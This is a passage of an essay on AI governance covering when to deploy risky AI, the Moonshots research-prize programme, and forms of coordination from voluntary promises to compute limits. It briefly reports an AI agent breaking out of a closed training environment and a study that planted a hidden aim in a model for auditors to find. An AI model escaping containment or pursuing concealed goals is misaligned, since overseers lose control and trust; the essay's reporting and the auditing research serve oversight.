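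These dates shouldn't be taken as advice for AI. The $500 figure is so large only because 3.8% is very close to the 4% discount rate. The result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, since faster growth is then a reason to adopt it sooner. The result is therefore most relevant to uses of AI whose failures would be very damaging and hard to undo.

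In this model, companies under laissez-faire adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI that floods its site with disinformation, even if the effect on democracy is disastrous. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a government could improve on laissez-faire by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors and letting the others use it. To do this, officials would need to know roughly which sectors were dangerous.

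The model's most questionable assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the model, the estimated chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, even if hardly any sector has adopted the technology. Thierer and other defenders of trial and error would object that people discover a product's faults mainly by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that society might learn more from early use in a few sectors, which could justify experiments.

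### Whose lives count

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses the potential for at least 100 trillion human lives. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would use up only a tiny part of the time available, whereas extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth a delay of ten million years.

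Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If the only alternative were never to build it, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it would raise life expectancy whenever

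(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom finds that the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

where p0 is the risk of disaster today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is 9.4 years. Valuing later years of life less, with a discount rate of 3%, extends the waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years. Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress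 often makes waiting pointless.

The same formula shows why Bostrom's two papers reach different answers. For people alive today, m0 is their death rate, 1 in 40 a year. For humanity as a whole, m0 is the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes everyone out. Suppose this is 1 in 1,000, and that safe superintelligence would remove almost all of it. With the same starting risk of 20% and the same safety progress, the best delay before launch rises from eight months, when the risk has fallen to about 19%, to 29 years, when it has fallen to about 1%. The *Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) also suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people would accept a higher one.

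Most people fall somewhere between these two positions. On LessWrong, critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, including Jan Kulveit, objected that counting the years people alive today would live leaves out other things they want, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another critic added that AI could make life worse than death, for example by letting a few powerful people enslave everyone else. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the statistician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom replied to his critics that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as a complete theory of ethics, and wanted to work out what one part of a more complicated theory implies.

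The case for haste would also weaken if anti-ageing treatments arrived without superintelligence, because fewer people would die while waiting for it. Bostrom agrees that the best delay would then be longer. Jones's results depend even more on assuming that longer lives can't come another way. When he gives future generations much more weight and AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, even with γ at 2. This is partly because society in his model must accept AI now or never. If people could adopt it 50 years later, later generations would still get the longer lives.

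### The value of waiting for information

Delay can be worthwhile even when the expected benefits of going ahead exceed the expected harm. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for building on wild land, which people can do later but can't easily undo. The advantage of keeping such a choice open until more is known is called option value.

For example, suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of being safe. Launching it now would be worth 100 if it is safe and −400 if it isn't, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. On average, an immediate launch is worth

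0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50

This is better than never launching. But suppose that developers could instead spend a year on tests that would show for certain whether the system is safe. The delay reduces the value of a safe system from 100 to 90, and the developers would scrap an unsafe one. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 90 = 81

so they should wait. Now suppose that the system would cure a disease that is killing people quickly, and a year's delay halves its value, from 100 to 50. Waiting is worth only 0.9 × 50 = 45, and they should launch now. The two choices are equally good when a safe system launched after the delay is worth about 56.

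The answer would also change if the owners could withdraw the system. If an unsafe system did only 20 of damage before they switched it off, launching now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, compared with 81 for waiting. Defenders of permissionless innovation usually have this situation in mind, and most AI products probably fit it. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios liability after the event works better than restrictions in advance, and he argues that regulation should respond to new information. That is a good approach to harms that people can detect and stop in time.

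### Delays that teach nothing, and rivals who do not wait

A delay has no option value if nobody learns from it. If the developers in the example waited a year without running tests and then launched anyway, the result would be worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 400 = 41, which is worse than launching at once. But tests don't have to be perfect to make waiting worthwhile. If they caught half of all unsafe systems and rejected no safe ones, waiting would be worth 61.

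Bostrom thinks that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Researchers can learn much more once they have the finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also prefers to base the launch date on test results rather than fix it in advance. This advice assumes that developers can contain the system during the pause, and that they would hold it back if it failed the tests. Pausing too early could do harm, because people might conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another one later. *Radical Optionality* argues for starting now to build up governments' ability to oversee AI, whatever one expects from the technology. This would make a later delay more useful without requiring a delay today.

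The models also mostly assume a single decision-maker, but in a race, a developer who waits may only let someone else go first. Suppose a rival has a system with a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the careful developer could prevent its launch by going first. The rival's launch would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0. Waiting is therefore still worth 81 if the rival holds back, but nothing if it launches. The careful developer should wait only if the chance that the rival launches is below about 38%. An agreement to wait would restore the full benefit of testing, provided that each developer could check on the other.

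### When nobody can measure the risk

All these calculations need probabilities, but there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate them. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. One response to uncertainty is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Lawfare published an argument that this rule justifies precautionary regulation of AI, because the potential harm is catastrophic and nobody can quantify it.

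Sunstein is more doubtful about the maximin rule in *‘We simply do not know’*. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made most sense when people can't estimate the odds, find the worst outcome intolerable and care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. Sunstein answers that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Jones's results suggest that this reply is stronger for health than for money, since people who are already rich gain little wellbeing from consuming more. The rule also gives no clear answer if both options could end in extinction. A society without advanced AI might, for example, fail to stop an engineered plague.

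Sunstein's more practical suggestion is break-even analysis, which asks how large a risk would have to be to change the decision. In the example where tests are perfect and delay does little harm, waiting is better whenever the chance that the system is unsafe exceeds about 2.4%, so someone who can't tell whether that chance is 5% or 50% still knows enough to wait. But if the chance could be anything from 0.1% to 50%, the analysis doesn't settle the decision, and a cheap preliminary test would be more informative than further argument about the odds.

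## What researchers, practitioners and experts can do together

Some work on AI is worth doing whatever the odds of disaster. A tool that takes over a teacher's record-keeping would be useful whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 50%, and so would a monsoon forecast for farmers who have never had a reliable one. Neither needs a new law. In December 2024, Cuéllar and colleagues proposed that AI practitioners should organise such work themselves, with help from experts in the relevant fields. *Communications of the ACM*, a leading magazine for computer scientists, published a shorter version in January 2026. In both versions, they ask what AI could do for people if researchers worked towards chosen results.

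### Guidelines and milestones

Nearly all of the paper's nine writers are computer scientists, so they interviewed two dozen experts from other fields as well as their own. They spoke with Barack Obama about governance, the novelist Neal Stephenson about entertainment, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, about science.

Salman Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, told Cuéllar and colleagues that perhaps 15% of homes would let in the world's best human tutors if they were offered free. IBM had already spent $100 million on an AI tutor that failed because many students wouldn't use it. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore want tutoring tools to serve teachers first, since teachers can get children to use them. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, pointed out to them that rich countries worry about AI displacing professionals, while poor countries have too few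 of them. The United States has 3.6 doctors for every 1,000 people, and Honduras has 0.5.

The paper sets out five guidelines:

1. Build AI that makes people more productive, in preference to AI that replaces them.
2. To create jobs, raise productivity in fields where lower prices attract many more customers.
3. Start with the drudgery in people's present jobs.
4. Expect AI's effects to vary from country to country.
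5. Measure those effects, using randomised trials where mistakes are dangerous, and keep measuring after release.

Cuéllar and colleagues support the advice to use AI to assist workers by arguing that people and AI make different mistakes, so a team should do better than either alone. Their medical examples are mixed. In one study, clinicians correctly identified 86% of skin cancers with an AI system, up from 81% without it, but in another, language models did better without the doctors. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did worse on average than the better of the people or the AI working alone. Whether teamwork helps probably has to be tested job by job, so the advice about measurement is the most valuable of the five.

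The guidelines lead to 18 research milestones in seven fields. A "Job Forecaster" would combine CVs, job advertisements and payroll records to show displaced workers which occupations are growing. A "Teacher's Aide" would help with lesson plans and marking, and researchers would judge it by the hours it saved and teachers' satisfaction. Another milestone is a standard procedure for auditing AI systems, because existing frameworks often don't specify which tests an auditor should run.

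The "Disinformation Detective Agency" proposed by Cuéllar and colleagues would give detectors of AI-made images to international organisations, which would examine suspicious images on request, much as anti-doping agencies test athletes. Companies would not publish the detectors, because forgers could then revise each fake until it passed. OpenAI built a detector that recognised 98% of the pictures made by its own image generator and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of pictures that weren't AI-made. Even with that accuracy, scanning 100,000 pictures of which 100 were fake would catch 98 fakes but also flag about 500 genuine pictures. Examining only pictures that somebody already had reason to doubt would reduce these false alarms.

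Some milestones are less definite. One is "an important scientific breakthrough" that advances the United Nations' development goals, and judges could argue for years about whether a discovery qualified.

### The precedents of chips and cars

Cuéllar and colleagues base their historical case on chips and cars, two industries in which government and business worked together. The US government bought most of the early chips and paid for university research on chip design. For cars, governments used petrol taxes to build roads, put up traffic lights and licensed drivers. Federal agencies later set safety and emissions standards for the whole industry, which individual manufacturers would have found hard to do.

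Emissions are the best evidence for this kind of coordination. Because exhaust fumes mostly harm other people, few drivers would have paid to reduce them voluntarily. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that new cars now emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models. The evidence on safety is less clear, because American deaths per mile driven had been falling for decades before federal standards. The economist Sam Peltzman also argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers had offset the standards by taking more risks.

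These precedents fit the paper's call for a public-private partnership better than its plan for paying researchers, because governments bought the chips, built the roads and enforced the standards. Cuéllar and colleagues want government to cooperate on AI by, for example, making medical data easier to share, but they expect technologists who have grown rich in the computer industry to fund the research. These donors can pay for better tools, but they have no power to make every company meet a standard.

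### When higher productivity creates jobs

Cuéllar and colleagues argue that AI can increase employment if developers choose the right fields. Between 1970 and 2020, programmers became far more productive, yet their number in the United States grew elevenfold. Better farm machinery, by contrast, reduced agricultural jobs, which by 2020 had fallen to a quarter of their 1940 level. They attribute the difference to the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price.

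Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by a, and competition cuts the price by the same factor. If the elasticity is e, customers buy a^e times as much. Since each worker now produces a times as much, the number of workers changes by a factor of

a^e / a = a^(e − 1)

| Elasticity (e) | Jobs if productivity doubles | Jobs if productivity rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −43% | −84% |
| 0.5 | −29% | −68% |
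| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | +41% | +216% |
| 2 | +100% | +900% |

The formula assumes that customers get the whole saving. If a company with little competition kept part of it, fewer jobs would appear. With e at 2 and productivity doubled, employment would not change if the price fell by 29% instead of 50%.

The growth in programming doesn't prove that demand for it is elastic. If programmers became ten times as productive, demand would need an elasticity of about 2 for the formula to give eleven times as many of them. But the population also grew by 60% and computers became much cheaper. Both would have raised demand for software even if programmers had never become more productive. Elasticity can also change. The economist James Bessen's *AI and Jobs* (2018), which Cuéllar and colleagues cite, found that employment in textiles, steel and car-making rose for decades as prices fell,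 then declined once most people had what they wanted.

Recent figures for programmers are ambiguous. In March 2025 Andrew Van Dam reported in *The Washington Post* that more than a quarter of American jobs in the official category "computer programmer" had disappeared in two years. The much larger category "software developer", which includes people who design programs as well as write them, had shrunk by only 0.3%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by mid-2025. That could mean demand is inelastic, companies need fewer beginners, or they had hired too many people during the pandemic. These figures also come from a time when it was unclear how much AI was speeding programmers up, and if a is close to 1, the formula predicts no change whatever e is. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so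 the next few years will be a better test.

The paper's argument is weaker when it claims that demand for healthcare and education is elastic. It cites shortages of nurses and teachers, but a shortage shows only that employers can't fill posts at current wages. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to insurance plans in the 1970s, the elasticity of demand for medical care was only about 0.2. With an elasticity that low, doubling productivity would cut jobs by 43%. But the experiment measured how patients responded to their own bills, and a government might respond to cheaper care by treating many people who now go without.

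Even an accurate estimate of elasticity is useful only while the work still needs people. If AI can do the whole job, customers may buy ten times as much without anyone hiring another worker.

### Paying for results

Cuéllar and colleagues propose inducement prizes of at least $1 million each to get researchers working on the milestones. An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever first reaches a stated target. The sponsor has to know what it wants but not who can do it or how, which avoids part of the planner's problem Hayek described. The drawback is that competitors pay their own costs and most get nothing back.

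The paper gives detailed rules for one prize, Rapid Upskilling. It would pay $1 million for a course of three to six months that raises the income of full-time workers earning $30,000 or less by at least $15,000 a year. At least half the people who start must finish, and at least half of those who finish must get the full rise in the following year. The course's organisers must provide pay records for 100 successful trainees and a costed plan for expanding to hundreds of thousands. A course that only just met both rates would have to enrol 400 people, of whom 200 would finish and 100 would succeed.

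These rules stop organisers from reporting only their best students, but they don't require a control group. Some low earners would have found better jobs anyway, especially if the course admitted people between careers. The target is also ambitious. Lawrence Katz and colleagues, in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), reviewed randomised trials of some of the best American training schemes and found average earnings gains of about 10% to 40%, whereas a worker on $30,000 would need a 50% rise. The prize might be too small as well. If training cost $5,000 a head, 400 places would cost $2 million, so a competitor would need some other reason to enter.

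Cuéllar and colleagues claim that inducement prizes have high success rates. Of the 18 they list, sponsors had paid out 12, a median of three years after launch. Sponsors had made a partial award for one more, two had ended without a winner, and three were still running. The XPRIZE Foundation has since awarded two of those three, for surveying rainforests and removing carbon from the air.

This list isn't a fair sample. XPRIZE ran 15 of the 18, while the US government alone has supported more than 1,300 prizes. The list also counts hundreds of contests on the data-science website Kaggle as one success, although a Kaggle contest normally pays the best entry however good it is. Even when a prize is paid, the result may not be used. Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 to a team that had improved its film recommendations by 10%, but never adopted the full winning system because the gain didn't justify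 the engineering work.

The list also can't show what would have happened without the prizes. XPRIZE cancelled its genomics contest in 2013 because companies were already making sequencing fast and cheap without it. If the contest had started a few years earlier with an easier target, someone might have won, and it would now count as a success.

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, comes closer to a proper comparison. From 1839 to 1939 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered awards for new farm machinery, and for part of that time it rotated the categories on a fixed schedule. The schedule didn't depend on which machines inventors already found promising, so a burst of invention in the chosen category was probably due to the prize. Brunt and colleagues found more entries and better patents in those categories, and medals had more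 effect than money. Zorina Khan is more sceptical in *Inventing Prizes* (2015), which draws on broader samples of inventors from Britain, France and the United States. She concludes that several famous success stories are inaccurate and that committees often awarded prizes badly.

Prizes can therefore lead to inventions that wouldn't otherwise have appeared, but we can't estimate how often from the figure of 12 out of 18. The evidence on medals is encouraging for a scheme that offers modest sums and has famous judges.

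The 2026 version of the paper adds advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product that doesn't exist yet. Cuéllar and colleagues credit these commitments with helping to produce COVID vaccines in the United States. They suit the milestones that depend on wide use, because the developer earns more as more people receive the product, whereas a prize pays the same even if no one uses the invention.

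### The Moonshots programme

Andy Konwinski, who co-wrote the paper and co-founded the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, pledged $100 million to start the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds computer science research. Its Moonshots programme, which put the paper's ideas into practice, chose four areas: science, healthcare, civic discourse and retraining workers. By November 2025, more than 600 researchers at 47 universities and other institutions in the United States and Canada had submitted 125 proposals.

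In April 2026 the Laude Institute gave eight teams $250,000 each and six months to compete for at least one laboratory worth $10 million. It also gave smaller grants to 17 others, bringing the total to $4.1 million. The seed money came as ordinary grants, but prizes were to follow because the institute required every winning team, according to its *Moonshots* page, to design a benchmark and an inducement prize that others could compete for.

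A team at the University of Chicago has already sent better monsoon predictions to 38 million farmers and is extending AI weather forecasts to poor countries. A project at Harvard and MIT aims to have at least 0.5% of Americans, about 1.7 million people, take part in structured political discussions within five years. The ARISTOS project at Carnegie Mellon University is closest to the Rapid Upskilling prize. Its team is building a virtual instructor for manual skills such as drone repair, on the theory that AI will automate these skills last.

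The institute ended up funding four laboratories. The Center for Edge Medicine (2026), run by two campuses of the University of California, announced on 5 November that it was one of them. It will combine readings from wearable sensors with medical records so that doctors can treat people before they become seriously ill, starting with heart, kidney and metabolic disease. The laboratories are too new to have improved anyone's health or income, so the programme has so far shown only that leading researchers will compete for this kind of funding.

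Konwinski reports that some applicants said their proposals wouldn't have existed without the competition. Applicants have an obvious reason to say so, but the question matters, because shaping achieves nothing if the market would have produced the same result. The eight projects differ a good deal on that test. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* (2026) describes a plan for an AI system that thinks like a mathematician. Within months, commercial systems were solving famous open problems, so this grant can probably add only openness, since Moonshots teams share their work. By contrast, companies are much less likely to provide forecasts to farmers who can't pay for them.

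### The dangers the plan sets aside

Cuéllar and colleagues say little about artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. They note that progress towards it may increase both the benefits and the risks they describe, then move on to current and near-term systems. None of the 18 milestones is a method for finding hidden aims in an AI system or for keeping control of one more capable than its operators. Someone who fears extinction could support every milestone and still think the plan barely changes pS, the chance of a good outcome with shaping.

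A reasonable reply is that nobody has to work on everything, and better diagnosis is worth having even if other researchers must deal with loss of control. But the paper also expects human workers to act as a safeguard when AI goes wrong, and whether they can depends on how capable AI becomes. In 2024 the paper could say that no single system both wrote good bedtime stories and played Go at a superhuman level. General-purpose systems have since taken on a far wider range of work, so planning only for near-term AI leaves out more than it did then.

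Another group of scientists started from the dangers of AI. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from rival American companies and leading Chinese institutions, met in Singapore to agree on what safety research the world needs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which builds on the International AI Safety Report, covers how to develop trustworthy systems, assess their risks, and monitor and control them after release. It also identifies research that competitors would themselves benefit from sharing. Aircraft manufacturers exchange safety information because a crash involving one company's plane also frightens the other companies' passengers, and AI companies might similarly share methods of testing for dangerous abilities.

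The Singapore group brought together people from both sides of a political divide, which Moonshots, with its North American applicants, didn't try to do. But the group only produced a list of priorities, without funding or deadlines to get the research done. Laude went from a call for proposals to funding 25 teams in ten months.

Prizes for safety research could combine the two approaches. Deciding who has won is difficult, since nobody knows which hidden aims a real system has. Researchers at Anthropic tried one solution in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it, and three succeeded. A sponsor could run a similar contest every year with harder models, although a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

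### Small sums and company ties

The four laboratories and the earlier grants total about $44 million. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI by early 2023 was more than 200 times as large. Philanthropy on this scale can't redirect the AI industry, but it doesn't need to outspend companies on work they aren't doing, such as building shared archives like the one AlphaFold was trained on.

David Patterson, who chairs the Moonshots programme and co-wrote the paper, argues that small laboratories can produce enormous returns. He calculates that $100 million of public money spent on his own laboratories at Berkeley led to more than $1 trillion in economic value. That would be a return of more than 10,000 to 1, but it includes value that others might have created without the laboratories. One of their best-known achievements was RISC, a simpler design for computer processors. IBM had already built a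 similar machine, and John Hennessy was developing another at Stanford. The laboratories may still have been an excellent investment even if the true return was a small fraction of Patterson's figure.

Company ties are a more awkward problem. Jeff Dean is Google's chief scientist, Patterson also works there, and Hennessy chairs its parent company, Alphabet. Cuéllar sits on the board of the AI company Inflection. None of the milestones would require a company to slow down or accept more liability for harm. But one is a system that detects when AI companies use copyrighted work and shares revenue with the copyright owners, which could cost those companies a great deal.

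Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, worries that an industry can bias research without any dishonesty by funding sincere researchers whose topics suit it, as sugar companies might pay for studies of exercise and obesity. He thinks research on retraining suits AI companies because it assumes that AI will replace workers. This is a fair point about the choice of topic, but the results could still be unwelcome to the companies. One of the retraining grants, for example, pays a Stanford team to measure how AI is changing more than 20 kinds of job, using randomised trials.

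His complaint about the selection committee is harder to answer. In the 2026 version of the paper, an independent committee of research leaders was meant to help allay fears of industry influence. But five of its 27 members were on winning teams, and those five were spread across four of the eight winners. They may have stepped aside when their own proposals came up, and such prominent researchers might have won anyway. But outsiders can't tell merit from favour when judges' colleagues are choosing between them and other applicants. The original paper's scheme was stricter, and would have barred any organisation that won money for a research centre from competing for the related prize. Barring judges from applying would remove most of the suspicion, but it would mean losing either some good judges or some good applicants.

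### Who is entitled to set the agenda

According to the Laude Institute, Moonshots began from the premise that the world's most consequential AI researchers "should be the ones deciding how AI gets used". The paper calls for a wider group that includes policymakers and the people who will use the technology. Yet *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of People*, Dean and Patterson's conference summary of the work, describes it as "by researchers and primarily for researchers".

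In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended scientists' right to choose their own problems. He thought researchers make faster progress by adjusting to one another's discoveries than they could under any central authority. Hayek made a similar argument about buyers and sellers. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued instead, in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), that research should pursue the goals citizens would choose together after learning what was possible and hearing what others needed. Experts know better than the public whether a virtual embryo is feasible, but they have no special knowledge of whether it matters more than cheaper childcare.

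Researchers and the public do choose differently. Since 2004 the James Lind Alliance in Britain has brought patients, carers and clinicians together in partnerships to agree on which medical questions most need answers. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared these priorities with registered clinical trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments the partnerships wanted studied, 37% of those in trials without commercial funding, and 86% of those in commercial trials. Academic researchers were closer to the public than companies were, but they still favoured drugs more than the partnerships did.

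How much this matters depends on who pays and who has to live with the result. Donors may spend their own money on better weather forecasts, and farmers who dislike the forecasts can ignore them. The public has a stronger claim if taxpayers contribute, and Bak-Coleman puts the US National Science Foundation's share of Moonshots at $17.25 million. The public also has a strong claim over AI that manages political debate, because whoever designs such a system decides what counts as a reasonable contribution. A Cornell team with a Moonshots grant plans to let outsiders check that its system stays neutral. That would help, but someone still has to define neutrality.

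Leaving users out is also a practical mistake. Cuéllar and colleagues think teachers largely determine which technology succeeds in a classroom, and in their 2026 version they say teachers should set the targets for classroom AI. The Moonshots committee consisted mostly of professors, company founders and executives. A few working teachers, nurses and trade unionists would have known more than the other members about which tools their colleagues would refuse to use.

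## Forms of coordination, from voluntary promises to a ban

Researchers and donors can usefully supplement the AI industry's work, but they can't make a company hold back a dangerous system. That requires developers to restrain themselves, agree on limits with their rivals or obey a government. Improving everyone else's defences can also make AI safer without restraining developers much.

### Voluntary promises

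A company that promises to test its models constrains only itself. The promise has force if employees, customers or rivals punish the company for breaking it. People who rely on promises usually assume that AI will go well if developers are careful, and that most developers want to be.

Han and colleagues modelled safety promises in a race between two developers. Before the race, each can offer to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and otherwise each may take risks without penalty. In one of their examples, a careful developer moves at speed 1 and a reckless one at 1.5. If one breaks its promise, the other can slow it by 1, to 0.5, but doing so slows the punisher by 0.3, to 0.7. The honest developer is then still faster, so the cheat gains nothing by breaking its promise. If punishment slowed both developers equally, the honest one would stop, which is a good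 reason to have an outside body do the punishing.

In the model, penalizing only broken promises works better than penalizing all risk-taking, because developers can decline to promise anything when the danger is small. But a reckless developer can escape every penalty by never making a promise, which matters a great deal if outsiders would suffer most of the damage.

In practice, voluntary promises rarely carry penalties. Sixteen companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored them on public evidence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some may have had good security that they didn't want to describe in public, so the scores measure openness as well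 as compliance. Still, outsiders have little reason to rely on promises they can't check.

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it.

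Companies do sometimes slow their own work even when it hurts them competitively. OpenAI says that it halted the training and testing of its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent had broken out of a closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this came "at a real competitive cost". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones, but its chief executive, Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The company's voluntary wait is therefore roughly a sixth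 to a quarter of the one he wants for everyone, which gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces caution.

Amodei hopes that if a careful company is in front, the others will raise their standards to match. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company which stays in front to set an example also makes its rivals develop AI faster. That may be acceptable if the example is good enough to prevent a disaster, but Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and on that view the extra speed is not worth it.

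### Stronger defences

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, which means strengthening whatever attackers might target with AI, so that society can absorb harm and recover. They doubt anyone can keep powerful models out of attackers' hands for long. They also worry that restricting AI to a few companies would leave everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards.

To limit email fraud, for example, email providers can filter suspicious messages and banks can delay unusual payments, whichever AI model the fraudster used. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect reports of AI accidents, hire people who understand the technology, protect independent researchers from lawsuits and help defenders adopt AI. These measures would require little change from AI developers.

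Resilience fails when defenders are too slow. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a security update. If attackers need 45 days to work out what the update repairs and write an attack, the hospital has 15 days to spare. If AI cuts their work to two days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days after each update. Installing updates faster takes money and staff, and hospitals short of both are the most likely targets.

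The approach also assumes that society will survive to recover. Backup systems and trained staff help after a cyberattack but not after extinction, so resilience appeals most to people who think AI's worst realistic failures are survivable. People who disagree can still support it because it would reduce the number of smaller disasters, but they will want other measures as well.

### Building protection first

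In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the strategy of getting protective technologies ready before dangerous ones. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, describes several kinds of protective technology. Some make a dangerous technology safer, as better methods of inspecting an AI system's aims would. Others limit the damage without changing the technology itself, as vaccines do, or replace it with something that does the same job.

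Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this idea into a programme in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, for "defensive acceleration", to contrast it with e/acc. Buterin likes technology and distrusts central control, so he wants inventors and funders to speed up tools that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. His examples include air filters that slow epidemics, software that programmers can prove secure, and Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds a correction to a post when people who usually disagree find the correction helpful.

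But many tools help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds software flaws, for example, helps owners repair them and thieves exploit them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the same tool can favour attackers at first and defenders later, as both sides get better at using it.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each side finds a given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, and that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker then has a usable flaw with probability

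p × (1 − p)

If p is 0.1, this is 9%. If the tool improves until p is 0.5, it rises to 25%. At 0.9 it falls back to 9%, and at 0.99 to about 1%. A much better tool is good for security in the end, but the period before it gets that good is dangerous. The defender can avoid most of that danger by getting the tool early. If the defender finds 90% of flaws while the attacker still finds only 10%, the attacker has a usable flaw just 1% of the time.

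Whether a tool is "defensive" often depends on who gets it first and how quickly they can act on it, and a funder can influence both. This reasoning suits software, where a single repair can protect millions of computers, but it suits biology poorly, because a laboratory that learns how a virus could become more dangerous may have no defense to offer for years.

Buterin came to think that d/acc might not be enough by itself. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested holding people liable for the harm their AI does and, if that failed, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The most powerful chips would need new permission each week from several international bodies and would stop working without it. He wanted this capability to be in place but did not want to use it yet.

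### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock make a broader case for building such abilities before anyone needs them. They argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI well, rather than regulate it heavily now or leave it to the market. They expect the benefits of AI to outweigh its risks, especially with sensible government, but think very powerful AI could arrive within about ten years. Setting up a competent agency takes a long time, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

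Most of their list concerns information. Companies would report on their most advanced systems, employees could tell officials about serious risks without losing their jobs, and friendly governments would share what they learned. Governments would also develop the ability to test models before release. Legal definitions would be easy to update, because a law that defines dangerous AI by today's methods may soon cover the wrong systems.

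Current arrangements show why a government might need legal powers to get this information. The testing group METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair concern, but a government office able to keep secrets could read the evidence.

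In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also suggests measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. If every leading company reported these figures in the same way, officials would have some warning of a sudden acceleration in AI development.

Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only negligible burdens on companies. That is plausible for hiring government experts and protecting whistleblowers, but less certain for compulsory testing, which could delay every release if the office were short of staff. The James Madison Institute's worry about choke points applies here too, though less to an office that can only collect information.

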